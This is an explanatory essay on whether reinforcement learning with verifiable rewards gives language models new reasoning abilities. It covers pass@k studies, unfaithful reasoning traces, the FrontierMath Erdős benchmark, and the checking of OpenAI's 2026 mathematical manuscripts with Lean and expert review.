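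*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which individual problems a model gained or lost the ability to solve during training. It took the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them after each pass through the training data. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable, including some from a benchmark that wasn't used in training. Meanwhile, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems, so the total it could solve could fall despite these gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight of eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

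A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so 256 failures don't prove that the model can't solve it. Some of the apparent gains may therefore come from problems that the base model could solve, but very rarely.

The losses also fall on rarely solved problems, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). Extra attempts help most on these problems, since a model gains little from a second try at a problem it already solves reliably. The paper's training method is designed to preserve the model's ability to solve them, and most of the method's advantage came from doing so. A final score would not show these losses, so the paper recommends also reporting which problems the base model solved and the trained model no longer solved.

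*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on problems a model can already solve can help it solve ones it almost always failed. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a solution needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its reliability to 98% per step, it succeeds in 36% of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

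Studies of the networks' internals reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a significant link by the end, and suggests that training built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how networks represent errors in arithmetic reasoning, and concludes that training improved behaviour by changing the final output probabilities, not these representations. The studies concern different features, so both could be right.

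Much of the evidence fits the view that reward training mainly makes existing steps more reliable, and the multiplication shows how much that alone can achieve. But this view gives little support to the claim about abilities, because that claim is about what the training data contained. A base model can have learned a procedure that its data never spelled out, so finding an ability in the base model doesn't show that it was in the text.

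### Right answers after invalid steps

A reward that depends only on the final answer gives a flawed derivation full marks if the answer is right. Millière and Buckner report evidence from Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and their colleagues that the validity of a model's written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its answer is correct. Stechly's group trained small transformers to solve mazes, using examples that included the steps of a search algorithm. Networks trained on examples with steps from unrelated mazes did about as well, and in some cases better on unfamiliar mazes.

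Irrelevant steps can help because every token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers. Millière and Buckner note that this lets a transformer solve problems that require too many sequential steps for a single pass. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from the additional computation rather than from the meaning of the words. It is less clear how much this applies to large commercial models, since the maze experiments used small networks on a narrow task.

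An invalid trace shows that the text isn't a faithful record of how the model got its answer, but the network may still have a valid procedure. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, a transformer learned to find the values of variables in short programs, in which one variable could be defined by another. It began with shallow rules of thumb and ended with a general mechanism that worked for any names and values. Other researchers found a general mechanism for syllogisms in language models, but the models' knowledge of the world could override it when a valid conclusion was false.

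In a mathematical proof, the written steps are the answer. If they are invalid, the model has failed, however it arrived at them.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing the claim about abilities requires problems whose solutions weren't in the data, and a mistaken announcement in October 2025 showed how hard such problems can be to find. OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers that contained solutions, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant he didn't know of a solution.

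One way round this is to write new problems and keep the answers private, as the research institute Epoch AI does with its benchmark FrontierMath. FrontierMath checks only the final answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model's reasoning was valid. The people who wrote the problems also knew how to solve them, perhaps with published methods.

Epoch's Erdős set consists of 68 problems that nobody is known to have solved. Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest from the 652 open problems on his site (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works without human help and has a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

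Epoch AI reports that Bloom wanted only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, so solving two of the 68 is a better result than it may sound. He estimates that AI systems had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. He also chose from the problems still open in August 2026, after earlier models had solved some of the easier ones.

### The October manuscripts

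On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%.

One manuscript contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved, is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. The claimed proof has a Lean version. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard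 to solve even approximately.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at $100 to $1,000, and one to twenty million tokens. Human involvement in the proofs seems to have been small. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the zeta result is an exception to the standard procedure and that people edited its text for readability.

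Two months earlier, OpenAI had published ten results by an early version of Astra. People did more of the writing for those, turning the model's arguments into manuscripts with its help. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens.

### Checking the proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised another fourteen. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

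A Lean proof rules out mistakes like the sign error, but it guarantees only that the steps prove the statement as written in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done so for the new results. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, announced in September, shows why this matters. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the accompanying paper and found that they didn't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

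The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the Unique Games proof had a Lean certificate but that people apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty in his field and thought seven were relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

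By the end of November, mathematicians had found more errors, some serious enough to invalidate a manuscript's conclusions until OpenAI corrected it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. More than half have no Lean proof, and these concern him most.

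The most thorough outside check so far was of a later result. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is one part of a famous unsolved problem. Five outside physicists examined the work at OpenAI's request and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines of code, corresponds to the problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

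Human mathematicians make errors too. The startup Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, the company found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers and could correct them all. The errors in OpenAI's manuscripts therefore don't show that the model can't do mathematics, but a result remains only a claim until it has a Lean proof or an expert's approval.

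### Many proposals and a reliable checker

A sceptic can accept every verified result and still defend a version of the statistical description, in which the model proposes many arguments by recombining familiar steps and a checker discards the bad ones. If each proposal has a one in a thousand chance of working, 1,000 proposals will produce at least one proof 63% of the time. The public would see the 372 successes but not the thousands of failed proposals.

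Some mathematicians' comments fit this account. Scientific American describes an Astra result whose main step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. It attributes the success to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. Leech and colleagues say that even the zeta manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

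This explanation is incomplete because a checker doesn't produce the ideas it checks. Even with only ten plausible moves at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 moves, far too many to search blindly. The model must already have given the right moves a high probability, even though nobody had solved the problem. AlphaZero also had a perfect checker in the rules of the game, but it still needed a network that had learned which moves to consider.

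The October figures also imply a limit on trial and error. If a complete attempt takes 20,000 tokens, a budget of one to twenty million tokens allows 50 to 1,000 attempts. Trial and error works best for finding counterexamples, since one is enough to refute a general statement and a candidate is often easy to check. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results.

If "recombine" means rearranging solutions in the data, a verified proof of an open problem therefore refutes the claim about abilities. If it means combining known ideas in a new way, the claim may still be true, but it then also applies to most human mathematics. A narrower doubt is whether the model had already seen the ideas. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had access to their data and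 used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

Researchers could estimate how much the model contributes, and how much comes from repeated attempts, by measuring how quickly success falls as they allow fewer attempts. If the model were guessing blindly, with a small chance of success each time, halving the attempts would almost halve the successes. A model that understood the problem would often succeed on its first serious attempt. Researchers could also have the model rate its confidence in each proof before they run the checker. If those ratings don't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, the system depends on the checker to identify the valid ones.

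Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the more than 3,600 problems that its model didn't solve, which would also be informative. If the model mostly solved problems for which a closely related paper had a suitable technique, that would support the patient-assembly account. If it also solved problems for which experts knew of no promising approach, that account would look much weaker.

Researchers could connect these results to the dispute over pass@k by giving a base model the same checker as a reward-trained model and far more attempts. If the base model eventually found the same proofs, reward training would only have saved time. The Erdős set already fixes the problems, the budget and the checker, but only two of its 68 problems have been solved, so there are very few successes to compare.
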